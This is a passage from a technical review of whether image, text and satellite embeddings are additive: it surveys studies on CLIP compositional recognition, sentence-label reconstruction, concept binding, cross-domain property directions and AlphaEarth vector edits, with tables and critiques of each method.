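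Averaging within each combination first also helps when properties are correlated, such as blue and the objects that are usually blue. It gives every combination equal weight, which removes the correlation as long as no combination is missing. Berasi and colleagues tried this on photographs in which the type of bird (water or land) was strongly correlated with the background. Classifying the pictures using only the bird arrows gave 86.4% accuracy for the worst-recognised group, compared with 44.4% using captions.

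To test unseen combinations, they built a vector for every attribute-object pair and labeled each test picture with the pair whose vector was most similar. UT-Zappos contains shoes of different types and materials. MIT-States contains everyday objects in different states, such as diced fruit. The table gives accuracy on combinations absent from the training pictures, with candidates limited to pairs that occur in the dataset.

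| Source of the vector for each pair | UT-Zappos | MIT-States |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's embedding of the full caption | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary sum of image vectors | 32.1% | 20.9% |
| Tangent-space sum of image vectors | 55.9% | 36.1% |

(The standard protocol adjusts how strongly the classifier favours unseen pairs and reports the best result, so these are best cases.)

The tangent-space sums did much better than the ordinary sums on both datasets, and Berasi and colleagues conclude that image embeddings are not close to additive in the ordinary sense. As in the circle example, an ordinary sum can have the wrong length as well as the wrong angle. The length matters if the scores are plain dot products, which tend to be higher for longer vectors. Rescaling the sums would correct the length without a tangent space.

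The image method does better than captions on shoes but worse on MIT-States. Berasi and colleagues attribute the good result on shoes to the number of pictures, about 1,400 for each material and 1,900 for each type of shoe. MIT-States has noisier labels and only about 260 pictures for each attribute and 120 for each object. The image method also has the advantage of using labelled pictures from the dataset itself, which the caption method doesn't use. With SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, the image method's lead on shoes nearly disappears (68.7% against 68.1% for captions), while captions remain well ahead on MIT-States (58.1% against 40.8%).

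### The right label from the wrong embedding

Good recognition scores do not show that the sum is close to the true embedding of the new combination. If the score of a pair is a dot product with the picture's embedding x, then

$$x\cdot(u_c + u_o) = x\cdot u_c + x\cdot u_o$$

When every colour-object pair is a candidate, the best pair is the best colour combined with the best object. The labels are therefore correct whenever separate colour and object classifiers are both correct, regardless of where the sum lies.

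Trager and colleagues prove a version of this for captions. If the most likely colour for a picture is the same whichever object we assume, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour we assume, the additive approximation gives the same label as the original embeddings, however large the interactions are. In their test on MIT-States, 360 ideal words identified the exact pair in 11.5% of pictures, compared with 7.7% for the 28,175 original captions. The ideal words' accuracy there must therefore come from something other than how closely they approximate the caption embeddings. On UT-Zappos, the captions did better, at 12.4% compared with 10.8% for ideal words.

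In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) compare a picture's embedding with the attribute's and the object's embeddings separately, then add the two cosine similarities. They tested this on Clothing16K, a dataset of clothes, with every possible attribute-object pair as a candidate. The harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen pairs was 92.2%, compared with 58.8% for the tangent-space sum in the same CLIP model. The separate embeddings were therefore enough to label nearly all the pictures, although their sum represented the pair poorly.

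Shoes were the exception, with 8.0% for separate scores and 16.4% for sums. Vaish and colleagues attribute this to how little the shoe pictures vary. When they rescaled the embeddings to spread them out, separate scores rose to 13.8%, and a variant that averages on the sphere reached 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for sums.

A direct test of the embedding would be to compare the sum with the average embedding of real pictures of a held-out combination. Berasi and colleagues come closer to this by giving their sums to an image generator that makes pictures from CLIP vectors. In their examples, the pictures showed both parts of the combination, even for unseen pairs such as an inflated boat. But a generator can draw a recognisable boat from a vector that is some distance from any real picture's embedding.

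Trager and colleagues also edit an embedding to search for photographs of one particular shirt. They start from the text embedding of "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtract the average embedding of pictures of shirts, and add the average embedding of five pictures of the target shirt. They score the searches by mean reciprocal rank, where a search counts 1 if the right picture comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The edited embedding scored 37.0%, compared with 17.6% for the unedited one and 28.4% for a method that trains a new word for each item.

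This edit mixes pictures and text, but it only requires differences between pictures to match differences between texts. Building a picture's embedding entirely from text vectors is harder. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that picture and text vectors have different geometries, so text vectors can't completely reconstruct a picture's embedding. Their method aims to preserve the similarities between pictures, without requiring each rebuilt embedding to equal the original.

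### Rebuilding sentences from their labels

Early tests on sentences copied the word analogies. In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) put word pairs from the Google test set into templates such as "They are going down to Chandler when they get cold", with "Arizona" replacing "Chandler" in the second sentence. If a sentence embedding is the average of n word vectors, subtracting one sentence from the other cancels the shared words and leaves the word offset divided by n. A correct answer may then reflect only the word vectors. Zhu and de Melo therefore added questions about negation and entailment (one sentence following from another), with wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Some wrong answers have the same words as the right one in a different order, so averaging the word vectors gives both the same embedding.

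In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test additive structure without analogies. They use 2,458 sentences from conversations with a digital assistant, each with three or four of 47 possible labels. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre.

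Guo and colleagues first use canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. With hundreds of coordinates, the search always finds some correlation, so they repeat it after shuffling the labels among the sentences. For the two models they tested this way, the correlations were significantly higher with the real labels. Like a successful probe, this shows that the labels can be read from the embedding, but not that the embedding is their sum.

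The second step tests the sum. They average the embeddings of sentences with identical labels, which leaves 90 combinations, and hold one out. From the others they find one vector per label by solving

$$A X = U$$

as closely as possible. Each row of A lists a combination's labels as zeros and ones, the same row of U is its embedding, and the rows of X are the label vectors. The prediction for the held-out combination is the sum of its label vectors. They repeat this for every combination and check how often the true embedding is among the five closest to the prediction.

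| Model | Cosine with true embedding | Cosine, shuffled labels | In top five | In top five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, a small sentence encoder | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2, a language model | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine, but comparing cosines alone would be misleading because Llama's sentence embeddings are so similar to one another that even shuffled labels give 0.815. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the shuffled cosine and 1 that the real labels close. This is 56% for the first two models and 65% for Llama. Llama scores highest on this measure but is the worst of the three at retrieval, so the results give no clear ranking.

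With the same correction, the decline in SBERT's later layers is modest. The cosine falls from 0.94 at layers 4 and 5 to 0.78 at the last layer, which Guo and colleagues describe as an abrupt drop. But the shuffled cosine also falls, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the share of the distance covered falls only from about 66% to 56%. The top-five rate falls from 66% at layer 4 to 59% at the last layer.

Another of their results suggests that much of the success has little to do with learned meaning. In BERT, an older language model, the top-five rate was 44% before any training, 55% after 20,000 steps, and 48% after two million. This is probably because sentences with the same labels share many words, so even random word vectors give them similar embeddings. The shuffled baseline doesn't control for this, because shuffling separates the labels from the words as well as from the meaning.

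The method did less well on single words. Guo and colleagues rebuilt 278 word2vec vectors by adding vectors for roots and suffixes. For example, they rebuilt "weightily" as the sum of "weight", "y" and "ly". The average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true vectors was 0.44, which is low but higher than in any shuffled control.

It is hard to tell why a particular reconstruction fails because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a missing label and a real interaction leave the same kind of error. A phrase such as "hot dog" involves a real interaction, since it is not the sum of its parts under any list of labels. A label is missing when, for example, a sentence has no location label but includes the name of a theatre, which may indicate where the theatre is.

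Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, use a simpler check that needs no labels. They join two phrases with a comma, embed the result with a model called OmniBind, and compare it with the sum of the two phrases' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 over 1,000 random pairs and 0.53 for triplets. They compare these values with 0.35, the average cosine similarity between synonyms of "car", and conclude that the embeddings are additive.

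That conclusion is too strong. A cosine of 0.61 is an angle of 52 degrees. If the two separate embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, an embedding of the joined phrase that has a cosine of only 0.43 with each of them has a cosine of 0.61 with their sum. The result may show only that "a, b" is somewhat similar to both a and b. Sums of unrelated phrases would be a better baseline than synonyms.

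### Does generalising require additive parts?

The measurements so far show a partial additive structure at most. Uselis and colleagues argue that a model which recognises every new combination of familiar properties must have the complete structure, with perpendicular directions for different properties. They start from three premises about an encoder and the linear classifiers trained on its embeddings:

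- Divisibility: for every combination of properties, some region of the space gets exactly those labels.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any valid sample of combinations label all the other combinations correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different valid samples give the same probabilities for every input.

Under the three premises, Uselis and colleagues prove that each property has the same offset everywhere and that the offsets of different properties are perpendicular. Their proof uses a known result about gradient descent, the usual training method. When a linear boundary can separate two classes, training converges towards the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. For k yes-or-no properties, a valid sample can be as small as k + 1 combinations: one starting combination and k others that each differ from it in one property.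 The proof also works if the valid samples are all those with just over half of the combinations.

The wetness and greenness example shows why the angle between property directions matters. Suppose a dry brown place is at (0, 0), a wet brown one at (1, 0), a dry green one at (0.6, 0.8) and a wet green one at (1.6, 0.8). These embeddings are additive, but the wetness and greenness directions are not perpendicular. If we train a wetness classifier on every place except the dry green one, the boundary with the largest margin is where the first coordinate equals 0.5. The dry green place has a first coordinate of 0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels it wet. If greenness ran along (0, 1) instead, the dry green place would be at (0, 1) and the classifier would correctly label it dry.

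Divisibility is the weakest of the premises. It follows from transferability and requires only that the embedding have at least k coordinates. But it assumes that one list of properties describes the whole input, which is not true of a scene with several objects.

Transferability is much more demanding, because it requires a classifier trained on any valid sample, even the smallest, to be perfectly accurate. In the example, a classifier trained on all four places would find a correct boundary, so the angle between the directions would not cause errors. Real models are trained on far more than k + 1 combinations and still make mistakes.

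Stability is the least realistic premise, and exact additivity depends on it. Suppose the four combinations of two properties are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 1). Largest-margin classifiers trained on any three of these points label the fourth correctly for both properties. The first two premises therefore hold, but the embedding is not additive, because the offset for the first property is (1, 0) in one case and (1.2, 0) in the other. Stability excludes this example because classifiers trained on different samples give slightly different probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also note that the proof assumes only the classifiers are retrained while the encoder stays fixed, whereas in practice an encoder is trained once on a single dataset.

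The argument therefore describes an ideal better than it predicts how real models behave. Uselis and colleagues measured how close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family of models trained on pictures alone) come to this ideal. They considered only the directions that linear probes use, rescaled so that no direction dominates. On three datasets of controlled pictures, sums of one vector per property value explained only 40–60% of the variance in these directions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline.

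The evidence for perpendicular directions is stronger. The average similarity was 0.53–0.55 between directions for the same property and 0.09–0.12 between directions for different properties. In an untrained network, the similarity between different properties was 0.32, so training appears to separate them. When Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations, models with more additive structure were also better at recognising unseen ones. This fits the theory, but a generally better encoder might improve on both measures without one causing the other.

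### Red cubes and blue spheres

A scene with two objects is a harder test, because a list of properties does not identify it. "Red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" contain the same four concepts, so adding up a vector for each concept gives the same result for both. The binding problem is the task of recording which property belongs to which object. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on this problem and on the related problem of telling "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube".

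CLIP is bad at matching pictures of such scenes with captions, and behaves as if each scene were an unordered collection of concepts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) found that linear probes can still recover the information about binding from picture embeddings alone or from text embeddings alone. The failure appears when the model compares the two types of embedding.

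*How can embedding models bind concepts?* explains how both can be true. Its main finding is that a scene's embedding is approximately a sum over objects, with one vector for the red cube and another for the blue sphere. Such a sum distinguishes the two scenes only if the object vectors are not themselves additive. Write an object's vector in the same form as for bachelors and spinsters, e = w₀ + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + α₁α₂t, where α₁ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and α₂ is +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. Adding the vectors for the two objects in each scene gives

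$$e_{\text{red cube}} + e_{\text{blue sphere}} = 2w_0 + 2t, \qquad e_{\text{blue cube}} + e_{\text{red sphere}} = 2w_0 - 2t$$

The colour and shape directions cancel, so the scenes differ only by 4t. The interaction t encodes which colour belongs to which shape. In an encoder with perfectly additive objects, t would be zero and the two scenes would have identical embeddings.

A probe can learn to read t from examples, even if t is small. Matching a picture with a caption also requires the interaction in the picture's embedding to agree with the one in the caption's. The same paper finds that CLIP combines concepts into objects in a highly complex way. The interaction for one combination is therefore probably not much help in predicting the interaction for another, which would make agreement between pictures and text hard to learn.

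The interaction also matters for editing. In a scene with a red cube and a red sphere, turning the cube blue means adding −2u₁ − 2t, while turning the sphere blue means adding −2u₁ + 2t. A general vector for blue, averaged over shapes, is −2u₁. Adding it moves the scene's embedding halfway between the two possible results, so the edit doesn't distinguish between turning the cube blue and turning the sphere blue.

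## One property across unlike kinds of image

A handwritten 3 and a hand with three raised fingers both show the number three, though their pixels have almost nothing in common. If an image model had one general direction for the step from two to three, adding it would turn the embedding of a handwritten 2 into that of a handwritten 3, and the embedding of two raised fingers into that of three. Sonthalia and colleagues looked for such directions. They required only that offsets be parallel, a weaker condition than the additive structure others have tested in CLIP.

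A direction for number is easy to find within a single dataset. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) sorted pictures along a straight line in the embeddings of seven image encoders. The average rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.84 for the number of people in one set of crowd photographs and 0.77 for age in one set of faces. Each line came from the same dataset as the test pictures, so these scores don't show whether the crowd line would also order pictures of hands by the number of fingers.

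### Pairing pictures that never quite match

The later study covers 46 encoders and ten property changes. For the change from two to three, it uses handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres. For age, it uses faces and hands, and for dog to horse, it uses pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. The other seven changes, such as clean to dirty, come from MIT-States, where each kind of image shows a different object or place, such as a carpet or a kitchen.

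No two photographs differ only in number, so Sonthalia and colleagues approximate matched pairs. They take n pictures of two and n pictures of three, all of the same kind, and choose the one-to-one pairing π with the smallest total distance between partners:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \| e_k - e'_{\pi(k)} \|$$

Here each e is an embedding of a 2 and each e′ is an embedding of a 3. If closeness in the embedding reflects similarity in everything except number, a slanted 2 should be paired with a slanted 3.

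Each pair gives an offset Δ. The score for a single kind, called direction consistency, is the average cosine between each offset and the mean of the others:

$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\Big(\Delta_k,\; \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq k} \Delta_j\Big)$$

To compare two kinds of image, they average all the offsets from one, such as dots, and take the cosine between that average and each offset from the other, such as fingers. As a baseline, they replace the tested offsets with offsets between pictures drawn at random from all the pictures for that property. Because they run m² tests, where m is the number of kinds, they count a score as above the baseline only if a t-test gives a p-value below 0.05/m².

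### From dry to wet and from dog to horse

Within a single kind of image, 99.1% of 2,530 tests beat the baseline, compared with 52.2% of 13,984 tests across kinds. The last column of the table shows how strongly the two scores correlate across models.

| Change | Above baseline within a kind | Above baseline across kinds | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
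| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |

The overall rate of 52.2% gives more weight to properties with many kinds of image, because each pair of kinds counts once. The unweighted average of the ten rates is 67%.

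Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a property's direction works across different kinds of image when the visual cue for that property stays the same. A horse has a horse's shape in both a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles show age on both faces and hands. But wetness may look like a shine on one surface and a dark stain on another.

The results also depend on the type of model. In a transformer trained on object labels, 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds failed for the change from two to three, and 11 of 12 failed for the change from clean to dirty. In a CLIP model, none failed for the first change and one failed for the second. Sonthalia and colleagues call the transformer's pattern fragmented linearity, because the model has a direction for each kind but no common one.

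### What a cosine of 0.2 leaves out

Beating the baseline is a much lower bar than being useful for editing. If v is a direction of length 1, the best edit along it adds the multiple s that brings the result closest to the target. The share of the squared offset that still remains is

$$\frac{\min_s \|\Delta - s\,v\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = 1 - \cos^2(\Delta, v)$$

With the best possible step length, a cosine of 0.5 between the added direction and the true offset leaves 75% of the squared offset unexplained, and a cosine of 0.2 leaves 96%. If the cosine is 0.2 and the step is as long as the true offset, the edited embedding is 26% farther from the target than the unedited one.

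For two to three, the cosines in five models were:

| Model and training | Within a kind | Across kinds, where above baseline | Comparisons that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer (object labels) | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 8 of 12 |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts of pictures) | 0.52–0.67 | 0.30–0.34 | 10 of 12 |
| DINOv3 (pictures alone) | 0.47–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 | 6 of 12 |
| CLIP (pictures and captions) | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 0 of 12 |
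| SigLIP (pictures and captions) | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 0 of 12 |

The four successes in the supervised transformer have cosines of at most 0.05, so the shared direction leaves more than 99.7% of the squared offset unexplained. CLIP passes every comparison, but its highest cosine across kinds of image is 0.29, which still leaves 92% unexplained. Some directions explain most of the squared offset, but only within one kind of image. For fingers in SigLIP, the cosine is 0.86, which leaves 26% unexplained.

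### Scattered offsets and different directions

A low cosine across kinds can arise in two ways. The offsets for fingers may be scattered around their own average, or that average may point in a different direction from the average for dots. We can separate the two effects. Scale each offset for fingers to length 1 and call the average of the scaled offsets m. Its mean cosine with the direction v for dots is then

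$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_k, v) = m \cdot v = \|m\| \cos(m, v)$$

The length of m is close to the within-kind score for fingers, so dividing the across-kind score by that within-kind score gives roughly the cosine between the two average directions.

In CLIP, the dots direction scores 0.11 on fingers and the fingers direction scores 0.74, a ratio of 0.15. On dots, the fingers direction scores 0.08 and the dots direction scores 0.51, a ratio of 0.16. The two ratios should agree because both depend on the same angle. For dots and spheres, the ratio is about 0.1 in the supervised transformer, 0.4 in CLIP and 0.7 in SigLIP. SigLIP's average directions for dots and spheres are therefore much more alike than you would guess from its raw scores of 0.54 and 0.49.

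The scatter may come from poorly matched pairs or from real differences in the correct edit between pictures, and the approximate pairs don't allow us to tell which. If it comes from poor matching, the average may be close to the correct edit, and the ratio of 0.7 is the relevant figure for editing. It means that the dots direction explains about half of the squared length of the average offset for spheres. If the correct edit really differs from picture to picture, the lower raw cosines are the relevant figures.

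### Weaknesses of the pairing and the baseline

However we pair the pictures, the average offset is the mean embedding of the threes minus the mean embedding of the twos. So if photographs of dirty kitchens tend to be darker, the direction for dirt also points toward darker images. The pairing changes only the individual offsets against which we score the direction.

The random baseline is also easy to beat, so the rate of 99.1% is unsurprising. A random pair is equally likely to be drawn in either order, so its expected cosine with any direction is zero. Within one kind of image, a score can exceed zero whenever the two groups have different average embeddings. A handwritten 3 has a different shape from a 2, so almost any model that encodes shape will beat the baseline, whether or not it represents number.

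Pairing also inflates the scores within a kind. Suppose six pictures all show the same number, and three of them lie at 1, 4 and 7 along some line while the other three lie at 2, 5 and 8. The closest pairing gives three offsets of +1, which agree perfectly even though the groups differ only by chance. Setting one pair aside doesn't remove the effect, because all six pictures determined the pairing. The effect is smaller in high dimensions. If pairing halves the average squared distance between partners, two random groups of 30 pictures should score about 0.13, and two groups of 100 about 0.07.

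That is too little to explain the scores for two to three, but it could account for part of a weak result, such as the 0.20 for clean to dirty carpets in the supervised transformer. A fairer baseline would split pictures of the same number into two random groups and pair them by the same method. A shuffle like the one used in the pairing consistency score for words would also help, because it would keep each picture's number and change only its partner. Scores across kinds do not have this bias, because the direction comes from pictures that were not used in the pairing.

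Sample size is a different reason to be cautious about failures across kinds. The study used about 151 pictures per kind and value for dog to horse, 100 for two to three, 74 for age and 30 for the MIT-States properties. Having five times as many pictures reduces random error by a factor of about 2.2, so part of the difference between the dog-to-horse and dry-to-wet results may come from the amount of data. The threshold is also stricter for properties with more kinds. A failed test means that 30 pictures were not enough to detect a shared direction, which may exist but be weak.

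### Why captions might help

Models with higher scores within kinds also tend to have higher scores across them, though Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The τ of 0.68 for two to three means that the measures rank about 84% of model pairs in the same order.

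Some of the correlation follows from the arithmetic above. The score across kinds contains the within-kind agreement as a factor, so it rises when offsets are less scattered, even if the angle between the average directions stays the same. But the ratios for dots and spheres show that the angle also differs between models.

Training on captions is a plausible cause. A caption can use the word "three" for both fingers and digits, whereas nothing in the pictures themselves links them. Consistent with this, every comparison between handwritten digits and another kind of image beat the baseline in CLIP and SigLIP, which train on captions, but none did in DINOv3 and MAE, which don't. There are only four models here, and they also differ in their training pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

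Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide a theory of how such an effect could arise. They consider two yes-or-no properties, such as shape and colour, and ask whether the direction for shape is the same in red and in blue things. The cosine between the two directions is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

where ν is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone. In the notation used for bachelors and spinsters, ν is the squared length of t divided by that of u₂, if the two vectors are perpendicular. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they prove that the cosine at the end of training is

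$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

with ν_x measured in the inputs and ν_y in the training targets. Now let the properties be number and kind of picture. If the step from two to three in the pixels of digits is perpendicular to the step in the pixels of fingers, and both are equally long, ν_x is 1. Targets that treat a digit 3 and three fingers as unrelated classes also have a ν_y of 1, and the final cosine is 0. Targets that name the number in the same way for both have a ν_y of 0, and the final cosine is 1.

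Real networks are not linear. Yang and colleagues find that networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. In a convolutional network they trained on rendered shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

Controlled experiments give better evidence about causes than comparisons between existing models. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of training data separately from its variety. They found that training on more combinations of properties produced additive structure and better recognition of new combinations, while more data alone did not.

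### Sorting is easier than editing

Sonthalia and colleagues tested transfer by using the direction from one kind of image to classify pictures of another kind. They subtracted the new kind's average embedding from each picture's embedding, then labelled the picture by the sign of the result's dot product with the direction. They calculated the average from ten labelled pictures of the new kind, five for each value of the property. Accuracy rose with the scores across kinds, with a τ of 0.77 for two to three, 0.66 for clean to dirty and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. They did not edit any pictures or embeddings.

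Successful classification is compatible with a direction that would make a poor edit. Yang and colleagues show that when the scores along the direction are roughly normally distributed, the error rate in the new context is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u is the difference between the class averages in the new context, σ is the spread of the scores there, and α is the cosine between u and the direction from the old context. Suppose that u is ten times as long as σ. With α = 0.2, the error rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. The direction labels 84% of pictures correctly but leaves 96% of the squared difference between the averages unexplained. With α = 0.5, it labels more than 99% correctly and still leaves 75%.

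### Averaged photographs and matched drawings

*DIFFCZSL* (2026) measures the same kind of consistency without pairing individual pictures. It averages the CLIP embeddings of all the MIT-States photographs of each attribute-object combination, then computes the offset between two attributes for every object that has both. The mean cosine between offsets for different objects was 0.19, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.13 and 0.23. With features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the mean was 0.20. Averaging removes much of the accidental variation between photographs, so poor pairing alone is unlikely to explain the low cosines. However, the comparison has no chance level, and it includes any two attributes that share objects, whether or not they are opposites.

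Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, avoided noisy labels by drawing scenes with people and animals in two visual styles. The same list of numbers set the layout in both styles, so the positions were known exactly. The researchers trained probes to read positions from DINOv3 embeddings in one style and tested them in the other. The average correlation with the true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for an untrained network, so the directions partly transfer. Although probes could read the positions well, all twelve together accounted for only 28% of the variance in the embeddings.

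The size of the change transferred much less well than the order. Kutluozen and colleagues had to rescale the predictions using half the pictures in the new style, and even then the probes explained only 16% of the variance in position when transferred one way and 31% the other way. An edit calibrated in one style would probably need a different strength in the other, even if its direction was right.

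## Satellite embeddings: making a place wetter by adding a vector

Places on land have measured rainfall and elevation, so after editing a satellite embedding we can check how many millimetres of rain the edit added and whether it also changed the elevation. Labels on photographs usually record only whether something is wet or dry, old or young.

AlphaEarth condenses a year of observations of each ten-metre patch of land into 64 numbers. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025) trained it on more than three billion observations from orbiting cameras, radar and laser instruments, together with elevation maps, climate records, land-cover maps and text. The model never receives a place's coordinates, but the place's embedding has to contain enough information to reconstruct what these sources recorded there. Elevation is one of the sources, which helps explain why a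 probe can read it from the embedding.

The squares of each embedding's 64 coordinates add up to 1, so the embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and training pushes them to spread evenly over it. Google describes them on its dataset page as "linearly composable", which means that users can average neighbouring patches or apply vector arithmetic and the results should still make sense. Averaging the patches of one field changes the embeddings much less than making a desert wetter would, and Rahman and colleagues tested the larger kind of change.

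### Twelve million samples with 26 measurements

The data cover a grid of points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States, with one embedding per point for each year from 2017 to 2023. That makes 12.1 million embeddings, each paired with 26 environmental variables such as rainfall, temperature, elevation, soil carbon and vegetation.

Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, had already shown that most of these variables can be read from the embeddings. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted 12 of the 26 with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.90. When a neural network predicted regions it had not trained on, its R² fell by only 0.017 on average. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) found similar results with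 linear probes. On held-out data, they predicted most yearly averages of moisture, vegetation and radar signals with an R² between 0.85 and 0.93, but the best probe for the date of peak vegetation reached only 0.23.

But the variables are far from independent. The coordinate that correlates most strongly with rainfall (0.78) also correlates with leaf area (0.76) and elevation (−0.70). Wetter places in the United States tend to be leafier and lower, so a direction that tracks rainfall across the country will probably track leaf area and elevation too.

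### Shift, transfer and analogy

The targeted shift starts from one of 500 places and one of six properties: rainfall, temperature, greenness, elevation, soil organic carbon, or evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air). It has four steps:

1. Take the place's 100 nearest neighbours and find the principal components of their embeddings. The first component is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to those before it.
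2. Among the first ten components, choose the one that correlates most strongly with the property.
3. Move the embedding along that component by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 of the neighbours' standard deviations.
4. Look up the closest real embedding and compare its measurements with those of the original place.

Rahman and colleagues compared this local direction with three baselines. The first was a global direction, the principal component of the whole country that correlates best with the property. The second was a random direction. The third, a geographic baseline, was the nearest real place with the desired change and involved no arithmetic.

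Global directions barely beat random ones. Local directions came somewhat closer to the intended change but substantially altered other properties. The paper reports these results in words and gives no figure for the geographic baseline, which would have shown how much change in other properties is unavoidable among real places.

Property transfer is harder. Suppose A is a forested mountain and B is a wet lowland, and we want A with B's rainfall. The method finds the local principal components at A that correlate most with rainfall, replaces A's values on them with B's, and leaves the other components unchanged. This can work only if those components don't also encode other properties. On a mountainside, rainfall often rises with altitude, so a component that correlates with rainfall may also correlate with altitude, and copying B's value would also copy some of the lowland's terrain. The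 edited embeddings did not match the expected profiles.

The analogy experiment also failed, but an error in its description makes the failure hard to interpret. The goal was to make a third place C wetter using the difference between a dry place A and a wet place B with similar terrain. The paper gives the formula as A − B + C, which subtracts the dry-to-wet offset and should make C drier. It later describes the offset as B − A, which has the right sign. If the experiment used the printed formula, it tested the opposite of the intended edit.

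The stated goal, a result that resembles C but has B's rainfall, is also a problem, whichever sign the experiment used. Adding the offset from A to B should increase C's rainfall by the difference between A and B, which matches B's rainfall only if C starts with the same rainfall as A. If A gets 300 mm a year, B 900 mm and C 600 mm, the result should be 1,200 mm, not 900 mm.

### Accurate probes that disagree

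Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a single principal component is a crude estimate of a property direction, so they repeated the shift with linear probes. They trained the probes by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on the whole country, on each of five regions and on the 100 neighbours of each place.

The global probes predicted the properties well, with R² from 0.84 for rainfall to 0.98 for elevation. The local rainfall probes had a median R² of 0.93. But the local and global directions for the same property were far from parallel, with a cosine of 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a greenness index and 0.36 for elevation, compared with about 0.10 by chance. The rainfall figure is a median of absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the local directions tend to point the same way as the global one.

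The probes also made worse edits than the principal components. A step of one standard deviation moved the target property by 0.007σ along probe directions and 0.073σ along local components. A probe can predict a property well but edit it poorly because part of its weight cancels other properties, but a tenfold difference is larger than we would expect in most such cases.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to curvature, saying that a direction fitted to 100 neighbours does not generalise one step beyond them on a curved surface. But the step is one standard deviation among those neighbours, so it stays within the neighbourhood. If the direction rotates between regions, that can explain why a global direction fails locally, but not why a local direction fails where it was fitted.

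Finding similar places worked better than constructing new ones. For each of 10,000 places, Rahman and colleagues took the ten closest embeddings and measured how much each variable varied among them relative to its average. The spread was smallest on the Great Plains (0.144) and largest in the Pacific Northwest (0.218), where rainfall and vegetation change over short distances. Some of this agreement may arise because the database contains seven years of each place, so up to six of the ten neighbours could be the same place in other years, with identical soil and elevation. The ten nearest places on the map would make a useful baseline.

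### A curved space or a varied planet

Rahman and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why local and global directions disagree. The first is that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, so the direction for "wetter" changes across it, just as "north" points in different directions in space from different places on a globe. The second is that the Earth itself varies, with rainfall related to altitude in one region and to distance from the sea in another, and a local probe picks up whichever relationship holds nearby.

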